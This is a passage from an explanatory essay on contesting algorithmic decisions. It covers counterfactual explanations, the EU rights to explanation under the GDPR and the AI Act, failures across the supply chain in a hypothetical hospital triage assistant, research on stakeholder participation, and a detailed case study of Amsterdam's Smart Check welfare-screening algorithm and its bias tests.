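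Whether the daughter discovers the bank's mistake about her debt depends on which explanation the bank happens to give. If it tells her that a debt of $6,000 would have been low enough, she will notice at once that she owes less than that, but if it tells her that she needed an income of $51,000, she will never discover the mistake. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage application and conclude that the bank would do better to ask applicants whether its records are correct.

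Other mistakes are hard to recognise without expert knowledge. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The model's counterfactual is that he would have been at low risk if he ate meat. This is useful to him only if he understands how iron links his diet to the prediction and how his disorder affects his iron levels.

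Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own "what if" questions to the model several times, with help from case workers who know the system and the law. This would make it harder for a bank to hide things, but it would also be expensive. The bank would have to limit how many questions each person can ask, because someone with unlimited questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. They also assume that software makes the whole decision. If a nurse can overrule the software, the patient would also need to know what the nurse did with its advice.

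### Decision makers who prefer not to know

Organisations can only pass on explanations they have obtained, and their staff may have reasons to avoid seeing them. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* summarises an experiment that used real data on $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Online participants played loan officers and chose whether to see an AI prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 if the borrower repaid.

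Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. They avoided it particularly when the researchers described it as a check on sensitive characteristics such as race and gender. When participants learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, they became 7.4 percentage points more likely to divide the loans equally. Some people seem to have wanted to use a profitable prediction without finding out whether it was biased.

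Observers disapproved of this. When they could fine participants who had followed biased recommendations, they fined those who had chosen not to find out 51% more. But avoidance wasn't always deliberate. In a second experiment, people offered about a quarter less for an explanation after receiving private information that made it more useful, and a short tutorial raised their offers again. Training might therefore prevent some of the avoidance.

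People playing loan officers for a dollar are not bankers, and a bank can require its staff to read explanations. But the bank itself has a similar incentive, with far more money at stake, which is a good argument for giving outside auditors access or requiring explanations by law.

### What EU law requires

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank may make such decisions if, for example, the customer has explicitly consented. Article 22 then gives the customer the right to have a person intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 gives her the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself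 be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

The Court explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

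The judgment therefore treats something close to a counterfactual as a possible explanation. The daughter's bank might comply by telling her about the $51,000 income without telling her about the error in her record. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations can't satisfy the right to contest. On their reading, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to the evidence they need. The right to express a point of view would include submitting new facts, and the right to an explanation would include testing other input values and learning how uncertain the result was. The claim about data errors is the safest, since the GDPR separately gives people rights to see and correct their data. A right to learn how 100 alternative models would have decided is much more speculative, and banks would object to the cost.

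Article 86 of the AI Act, which Günther and colleagues summarise, adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act's list includes credit scoring and emergency triage, so a triage patient in the EU could use Article 86 even though Article 22 probably doesn't cover her case, because a nurse makes the final decision.

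Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Act originally scheduled. But a 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for the systems on that list, in Articles 8 to 15, until 2 December 2027. These include developers' duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output. Until then, a hospital may not have the information it needs to give a good explanation, and it might argue that the right can't be enforced before the rules the right depends on. Article 86 also gives patients a right only to an explanation. A patient who learns that the software rated her as less urgent isn't entitled under it to a different rating, or to have a nurse hear her out first.

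## What is lost between developer, deployer, user and affected person

If the patient gets an explanation at all, it comes after the assistant has ranked her. By then the model developer, the vendor, the hospital and the nurse have all made choices that affect her wait. The vendor's testers confirmed her worry that the assistant ranks people lower if they play down their pain, but the hospital never received their report. Her concern can also get lost at several other points.

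### From the developer to the waiting room

The developer tests a general-purpose model for problems such as hate speech, help with weapons and wrong answers to medical questions, without knowing that anyone will use it to rank patients. The vendor receives access to the model, some test scores and a warning that the model can make mistakes, but nothing about patients who play down their pain.

The vendor gives the hospital a manual and a summary showing 94% agreement between the assistant and experienced nurses. It does not share the result about understated pain.

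The hospital then puts the assistant's urgency level at the top of the screen, makes nurses type a reason if they change it, and allows about three minutes per patient. Its training shows nurses which buttons to press. The nurse sees "less urgent", with a line about mild discomfort and a normal pulse, and the patient hears only that she should take a seat.

| Party | What it knows about her concern | What it could change | Reason to act |
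|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | The model itself | Weak, since the vendor is one customer among thousands |
| Vendor | The test result | Instructions and safeguards | Mixed, since sending cases back to nurses makes the product look less useful |
| Hospital | Nothing specific | The workflow, the training and the contract | Strong, since it may be liable if she gets worse while waiting |
| Nurse | How the patient looks and sounds | This patient's urgency level | Strong, but the queue is long |
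| Patient | That she always plays down her pain | What she tells the nurse | Strongest, but she doesn't know about the software |

The hospital is probably best placed to help, because it could tell nurses to ask a second question without changing the software. To do this, it needs only one page of the vendor's report, which it doesn't have.

Information also has to travel back to the vendor. If the nurse notices how ill the woman looks and raises the level, this patient is fine, but the vendor learns nothing unless somebody collects and reviews such changes. If the nurse doesn't notice and the daughter complains, the hospital will probably file the complaint under waiting times. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that many organisations lack the skills to turn user feedback, complaints and appeals into product changes.

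One remedy is to write down what each group, including affected communities, is responsible for at every stage from the original idea to monitoring. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that does this, in which outside reviewers then interview each group about whether it did its part. The researchers tried the review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They report early signs that it finds problems specific to each system, but two trials and six expert interviews can't show that it improves results for tenants or patients.

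### Parts that pass their tests and fail together

The assistant could still treat the patient badly even if every party did its own part well. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use *cascade* for the way components of an AI system act on one another's results. In their example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside company's classifier labels this a crisis, the system adds a crisis plan, the language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but similar ones are easy to construct.

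Suppose the triage vendor has added the safeguard that sends low urgency levels for stomach pain back to the nurse. It looks for words such as "stomach", "tummy" and "belly", and it works on all fifty complaints that testers try. Another team then adds a component that puts patients' words into medical language, so "a bit of discomfort in my tummy" becomes "mild abdominal discomfort". Doctors check the translations and find them accurate. But the safeguard now receives the translated text, which contains none of the words it looks for, so it never sends the case back to the nurse. The model may also give too much weight to "mild", because in medical notes that word usually records a clinician's judgment rather than a patient's politeness.

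The nurse's check may also add less protection than it seems to. Suppose tests show that the software ranks 10% of seriously ill patients too low, and that nurses working alone also rank 10% too low. Let *A* be the event that the software misses a seriously ill patient and *B* the event that the nurse does. The probability that both miss her is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

where P(*B* | *A*) is the probability that the nurse misses a patient whom the software has already missed. If their errors are unrelated, this is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 10 patients in a thousand. But both of them rely on what the patient says, and the nurse has just read the software's answer. If she misses 60% of the patients whom the software missed, the figure is 60 in a thousand. The two separate tests are compatible with anything from none to 100. To find out, someone has to test nurses using the software,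 with patients who understate their pain.

Neumann and Singh complain that most evaluations examine only the model or a single component, or test the finished application without looking inside it. Testing the finished application could catch both of these failures, but Neumann and Singh point out that it often can't show what caused them, because each company sees only its own components. Publishing the model's weights helps only partly, since the software around the model may remain hidden. The hospital can stop using the assistant without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to decide whom to ask for a repair. Otherwise the vendor can blame the model and the developer can blame the vendor's instructions. The hospital would also have to repeat the test whenever somebody changed a component, and it may not hear about every change.

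### What guidance recommends and what companies do

Talking to patients before building the assistant might have prevented some of this. Official guidance on responsible AI often recommends involving stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in a system. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared this guidance with what companies do in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, UN bodies and campaign groups but no companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

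| Benefit that guidance expects | Organisations that mention it (of 29) | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people gain power over decisions | 26 | 11% involved people for this reason |
| Developers understand the setting better | 26 | 58% wanted to understand people's needs, mainly those of users and customers |
| Developers foresee risks | 22 | They paid attention mainly to legal, financial and reputational harm |
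| The public understands and trusts AI more | 16 | 14% gave public trust as a reason |
| Outsiders can scrutinise the system | 15 | 5% used any method that involves the public |

When companies consult people, they usually choose those who can help them sell a product or stay within the law. Typical users took part in 58% of the projects and outside experts in 23%. Although 32% of practitioners thought their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% involved such people, so at least roughly two thirds of the projects expected to affect non-users consulted none of them. Similarly, 28% thought their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved members of the public.

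Consultation also came late. The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose with its users or other people it would affect. A patient consulted at that stage can say that the urgency level is hard to read, but not that she would prefer a second nurse to the software.

Kallina and colleagues also found that companies were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. This is weak evidence that expected effects make no difference, because only about 14 respondents had involved affected non-users. The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers advertised the study as one about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, so the usual practice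 may be worse.

### Outsiders who do get a hearing

The review of industry practice by Deng and colleagues is somewhat more encouraging. Studies from before 2022 contained little evidence that companies involved users in responsible-AI work. More recent ones describe users helping to test and audit systems, and customer-service staff passing on reports of harm. Companies most often engage users, experts in a particular field, and the workers who label data. In healthcare, the experts include doctors and medical ethicists. They may well speak up for patients, and some have objected that companies put speed and profit ahead of care, but a doctor may not know how patients feel about being ranked by software.

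The patient and her daughter belong to none of these three groups. The nurse is the user, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that it had consulted users, clinicians and data workers without speaking to any waiting patients or relatives. The review can't show how often this happens because the participants in its studies were companies' staff, not the people affected. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

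Data workers might spot the patient's problem before anyone builds the assistant. Someone who labels old triage notes could notice that older people with serious illnesses often describe their pain as slight. But if the instructions are to go by the patient's words, the worker will label these cases as mild and the model will learn from those labels. Deng and colleagues report that such workers have few ways to question their instructions, partly because they often work for a contractor that stands between them and the AI team.

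*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one, and reports interviews with 12 of them: three data workers, three activists, three researchers and three developers. The term doesn't cover everyone who encounters AI without choosing to. A hospital patient, for example, would be a primary stakeholder in an AI system that affects her directly. She could also become a secondary one if the hospital let the vendor train its model on her records.

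Ajmani and colleagues think meaningful participation requires people to be informed, then to consent, and then to have some power over the result, with each step depending on the one before. Most of the data workers they describe did not have all three. A volunteer moderator knew that companies trained AI on her online community's work, but could refuse only by leaving the community. A paid moderator agreed to a job that her interviewers called slightly challenging, and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She hadn't realised that her work was training an AI system. By contrast, a therapist who labelled sessions for a mental health company could turn down any that she found too distressing, and she was proud of the work.

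Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, so their interviewees probably knew and cared more about the subject than most people whose data ends up in a model. One activist worried that teaching the public about AI would shift responsibility onto individuals, when nobody expects people to understand how their kitchen appliances work. Similarly, a waiting-room leaflet advising patients to describe their pain in terms the software can use would make them responsible for correcting the vendor's mistake.

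### Reasons for not asking

Some obstacles to consultation are real. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, experts were expensive and had little time, and some attempts to involve them failed because of budget or schedule limits. Every healthcare study in the review found that privacy rules made it hard for developers to share data even with doctors. Managers were reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders. Companies also had trouble finding members of marginalised groups, partly because the law restricts collecting data on things like ethnicity.

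A developer of general-purpose models also can't interview the patients of a hospital it doesn't know about. Kallina and colleagues list this problem as an open question for researchers, along with how to involve affected people when a supplier has no contact with them. Their interviewees did not include this problem among their reasons.

These obstacles don't affect every party equally. The vendor knows what its product is for. The hospital sees older patients every day and can ask what worries them about triage without showing them any code or anyone else's records. It can't retrain the model, but before signing the contract it could require the vendor to test for those worries and share the results.

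Other reasons are harder to defend. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten people. Eight saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what consultation might reveal, and seven saw conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This person had also reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about bad publicity. More money and better recruitment wouldn't solve this problem, which resembles the pressure on testers to let a product pass.

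### What the law asks of the hospital

Kallina and colleagues think that legal pressure could change companies' incentives. The 28% of practitioners who involved people to meet legal requirements ranked that reason second in importance. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will place duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems such as the triage assistant. The hospital will have to assign trained staff to oversee the assistant, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. It will also have to tell patients that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Unlike the right to an explanation, this duty doesn't depend on a patient making a request. Patients would at least know about the system, so a lack of knowledge would no longer keep them from objecting.

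Article 27 also requires a deployer to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. This applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which should cover most hospitals, and to banks that score borrowers' credit. The hospital must describe how and how often it will use the assistant, which groups the assistant may affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the assistant and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. It must then notify the authority that supervises the market.

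None of this is binding yet. Deployers must comply with Article 27 from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission has published a draft questionnaire for deployers to fill in and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the postponement of the high-risk rules partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

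The Act does more to move information down the chain than up it. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them, and vendors of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions. The hospital must report serious incidents and risks back up the chain. It would have to report a death in the waiting room, but probably not a patient's fear that the software misunderstands her or a nurse's habit of quietly correcting it.

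Article 27 also doesn't require the hospital to ask patients anything. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. The General Data Protection Regulation is a little stronger, and already applies. An organisation planning risky processing of personal data, such as large-scale use of health records, must assess its effects and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned. A reluctant hospital could easily argue that asking patients isn't appropriate.

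A hospital may also carry out its assessment too late, after the vendor has finished the product. Kallina and colleagues would prefer a compulsory assessment at the start, in which companies report how they settled a system's purpose with the people it will affect. Deng and colleagues warn that organisations can satisfy such rules with committees and paperwork that change no decisions. A hospital that has already paid for the assistant could list "older patients" as an affected group, name the nurse as the safeguard against error, and never find out that some of those patients play down their pain.

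## Amsterdam's welfare-screening experiment, where the methods were combined

The triage assistant is hypothetical, but Amsterdam tried to combine technical methods with consultation in a real system. From 2019 to 2023, the city developed Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. It chose a model simple enough for people to interpret, tested it for bias, had employees check its results, and sought advice from a council that included welfare recipients. The city was both developer and deployer, so the people who would use the model did not depend on an outside vendor for the test results.

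### Fewer investigations, better aimed

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for welfare and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home, sometimes unannounced. The fullest account of the project is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In it, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, says that more than half of the investigations into applications find nothing wrong. In those cases, the city may have "wrongly harassed people", and the applicant may have waited longer for money she needed.

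Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, so the city saw early checks as a way to protect them from debt.

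Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch government's childcare benefits disaster. The government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over this in 2021.

### A model that staff could read

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. In its basic form, the score is

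score = σ(β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅))

where *x*₁ to *x*₁₅ are 15 facts about the applicant, each *f* is a curve learned from past cases, β₀ is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Staff could read off how much the number of addresses on file had raised somebody's score, without LIME or SHAP. The 15 facts also included the applicant's total assets and any earlier benefits. The city left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

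The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor guide to ordinary applicants. The city had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, while its caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could learn the same bias.

The city's safeguard was a human check rather than a classifier. In the pilot, an employee took each flagged application through a flowchart of six questions (Çapkurt, 2025, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*). One question was whether the three facts that most influenced the model's score clearly pointed to a problem. If the employee thought the case needed investigating, a specialist investigated and advised a third employee, who made the decision. The check could spare people a pointless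 home visit. But an employee who starts from the facts that raised the score may be inclined to agree with it, much as a nurse may be influenced by the triage assistant's answer. The city trained its staff to guard against this.

The city told applicants about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. They may not have minded, or they may have feared that opting out would look suspicious. The model was explainable to staff, but Çapkurt, a legal scholar who is also vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, found it unclear whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had flagged them.

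### "Is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

The city presented its plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. The council advised the city on work and income and had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The project team explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis, and answered questions, according to the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam.

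Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, recalled that the members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" For an applicant whose papers are in order, the answer depends mainly on whether the algorithm makes a needless investigation more or less likely. The city expected the algorithm to make one less likely. The council remained unpersuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop.

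| What the council objected to | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory | Removed age and other variables that might cause bias, and used fewer variables overall |
| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities | Took more care to show that it used the data responsibly, but still had the model score applications |
| Using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control | Listed Smart Check in a public register in spring 2023, and told the city council about it in the month it planned to start the pilot |
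| The experiment itself | Carried on |

The council called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, instead lists proportionality as an advantage, since a more accurate model would lead to fewer needless investigations. But the council objected to the screening as well as the investigations. Even a model that made no mistakes would have to process every applicant's data to find a few irregularities.

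The city had some good replies. Its caseworkers already read every application, and until 2007 it sent someone to every applicant's home. Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which a fraud figure doesn't include. But these replies don't settle how much scrutiny people whose applications are correct should have to accept so that the city can find the incorrect ones.

### Four ways to count a wrong flag

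In May 2022, the city's analysts tried the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and the city compared the mistakes across groups.

These were bias tests, which measure how a model treats ordinary cases, not adversarial tests. An adversarial tester might have written applications from honest people with unstable lives, such as a woman who has had four addresses in a year because she keeps losing her room, and looked for harmless details that raised their scores above 0.56. The journalists who later examined Smart Check came closer to this when they built a hypothetical applicant to see how the model would score that person.

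Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model. "Wrongly flagged" means that the model flagged an application that didn't need investigating.

| Measure | What it divides | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Everyone flagged ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
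| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who didn't need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |

The false positive share is the flag rate times the false discovery rate:

- Non-Dutch: 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.177
- Dutch: 0.3458 × 0.3960 = 0.137

The model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 177 of those flags were wrong. It flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 137 of those flags were wrong. A flag was therefore more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but non-Dutch applicants still received more wrong flags because the model flagged them much more often.

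The city decided to equalise the false positive share. Officials had considered what a needless investigation does to people and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The choice was reasonable, but it was a value judgment, and it determined which group could claim that the model was unfair to them. If the city had chosen the false discovery rate, it would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

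The false positive rate, despite its similar name, covers only applicants who had nothing that needed investigating. The figures imply that this group was about 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68 ÷ 43.88) and 53% of Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 25.86). The model wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants in this group and 26% of the Dutch. By this measure the non-Dutch were 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with 29% by the city's measure. An applicant who knows her papers are in order would want this figure if she wondered whether the city would investigate her anyway, and it is probably closer to what van der Vliet was asking about.

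Equalizing the false positive share, the city's measure, would not have closed this gap. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been 13.7 ÷ 40.3, or 34%, still about a third higher than the Dutch rate.

The general reason is an equation that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that needs investigating, FDR the false discovery rate, and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of cases needing investigation that the model misses. Then the false positive rate is

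FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different values of *p*, a model that makes mistakes can't have the same false discovery, false negative and false positive rates for both. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps between the groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

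The city's measure did have a practical advantage, because calculating it only required re-examining the applications that the model had flagged. The false positive rate also depends on how many of the unflagged applications were in order, and for those the city relied on its caseworkers' judgment. If caseworkers were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the real value of *p* for that group was lower than these figures suggest.

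### Correcting for nationality

The first test also showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, who made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless it could correct the model, so it reweighted the training data. In an invented example, the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 carry the label "worth investigating", and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 do. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, there would be 50 in each group. The standard technique gives each case a weight equal to the expected number divided by the actual number:

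- Western and worth investigating: 50/40 = 1.25
- Western and not worth investigating: 50/60 = 0.83
- Non-Western and worth investigating: 50/60 = 0.83
- Non-Western and not worth investigating: 50/40 = 1.25

The model then learns as if half of each group needed investigating, so facts that merely hint at an applicant's nationality improve its predictions less.

After the city reweighted its data, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

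The city corrected only for nationality, so men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false discovery rates widened substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city didn't notice because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the model could treat migrants fairly overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

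### The pilot

In 2023, the city used Smart Check on real applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates this use from June to August, but the city's own documents give April as the start. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (26%).

Accounts of the results differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the city investigated more people than before, and that these investigations were barely more likely to find a problem. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The dispute is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing from the same months to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center story, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside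 the model.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which is plausible for a model trained mostly on cases worth investigating. The city could easily have raised the threshold. The bias was harder to explain. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test.

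The city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, and this may be the better description. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that half of the applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. De Zwart's smaller groups would contain too few people to check reliably. Dividing the applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and four age bands would leave about 50 people in an average group, with only a handful of wrong flags among them.

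In late November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. De Koning and others had wanted about another year of testing. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the real questions are how much is acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. A longer pilot would have measured the bias more precisely, but it couldn't have settled those questions.

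### Whether the tests asked the right question

De Koning doubts that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and that its members were afraid of another scandal. He may be right that no version would have satisfied them, but that doesn't make their objection a mistake. If the city was unwilling to accept a refusal, it wasn't really consulting them on whether to build the system.

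Officials and technical experts have a better argument about what replaced the algorithm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that by stopping the pilot, the city also chose to return to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Van der Vliet readily agreed that the existing system discriminated, and added that the council had always said so.

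So the critics can't claim that abandoning Smart Check made welfare screening fair. But Berkers and Chen compare two ways of choosing whom to investigate, while the council's complaint about disproportion was partly about whether the city should profile applicants at all. De Zwart said the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She felt that by the time she heard of the project, the city was informing councillors rather than asking them.

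People at city hall did consider these questions. The city carried out a data protection assessment, which EU law requires to cover necessity and proportionality, and a separate human rights assessment. Its data protection officer and the Personal Data Commission also approved the project. But the bias tests couldn't determine whether the system should exist, because they started from a model the city already meant to use. The group that said it shouldn't exist could only advise the city.

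The critics weren't opposed to every use of data. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. It would probably use some of the same records and make mistakes too, but people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. Van der Vliet could fairly easily have told her members that such a system would benefit them. She and other advocates also wanted the city to address its distrust of recipients, the burden of documenting every change in their lives, and rising living costs. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired people to talk to residents instead.

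### Which concerns met the four conditions

The council's objection to using age came closest to being fully captured. The council could state it in the method's terms, as a variable to delete. Its members judged for themselves that using age was discriminatory, their view was not lost in an average, and the developers changed the model.

The concern about needless investigations was captured less well. The false positive share measured it, and a high share could stop the project. But city experts decided which flags were wrong, and the measure counted each wrong flag equally, whether it would lead to a request for a bank statement or a stranger looking through someone's bedroom. Welfare recipients know much more about that difference than data scientists do. Aggregation also hid part of the problem, since the figures for nationality did not show what happened to parents.

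The charge of disproportion failed the first condition because it could not be expressed as an error rate or in any of the model's 15 curves. An explanation of a loan refusal can't show whether the bank's rule is fair for much the same reason. The council therefore had to make the charge in a letter. In its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, openresearch.amsterdam later cited the council's "valuable input" on the design and use of Smart Check, and noted in general terms that the city sometimes decides against what citizens say.

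One case can't show how often this happens, and Amsterdam was unusually open, sharing several versions of the model with reporters. Privacy law kept it from handing over applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. Relying on the figures therefore means partly trusting the city, which couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. The city also ran no adversarial tests, so the case doesn't show what they would have found. But it does show that a readable model, bias tests, human checks and consultation don't always deal with affected people's objections, even when used together.

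The fourth condition is the hardest to judge, because the city did eventually end the project, as the council had asked. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council's concerns helped bring this about. That may be true, since Groot Wassink told councillors that some parties would have rightly criticised him for defending a biased algorithm. But the project continued for twenty months after the council's letter, and he gave the bias analysis as his reason for ending it. If that analysis had found no bias, the city would presumably have continued without answering the charge of disproportion.

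The Participation Council had asked councillors to end Smart Check, but it no longer existed when they agreed two years later, in April 2024, to end it for good. The city council had abolished the Participation Council that January because an evaluation found that the participation system wasn't working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and it commits the city to consulting organisations that represent welfare recipients until a new participation system is in place.

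## Asking affected people directly about their values

Amsterdam's Participation Council could only react to an algorithm the city had already planned. Other projects begin by asking people what they value and then try to build the answers into the system. Asking people about their values and recording their answers is called elicitation. A hospital could use it to learn that a patient wants a person to hear her out before she is ranked.

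### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s. Designers using this method identify the people a technology will affect and the values at stake, ask or observe those people, and change the design where it conflicts with what they find. The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. At the triage desk, the nurse is a direct stakeholder, and the patient and her daughter are indirect ones.

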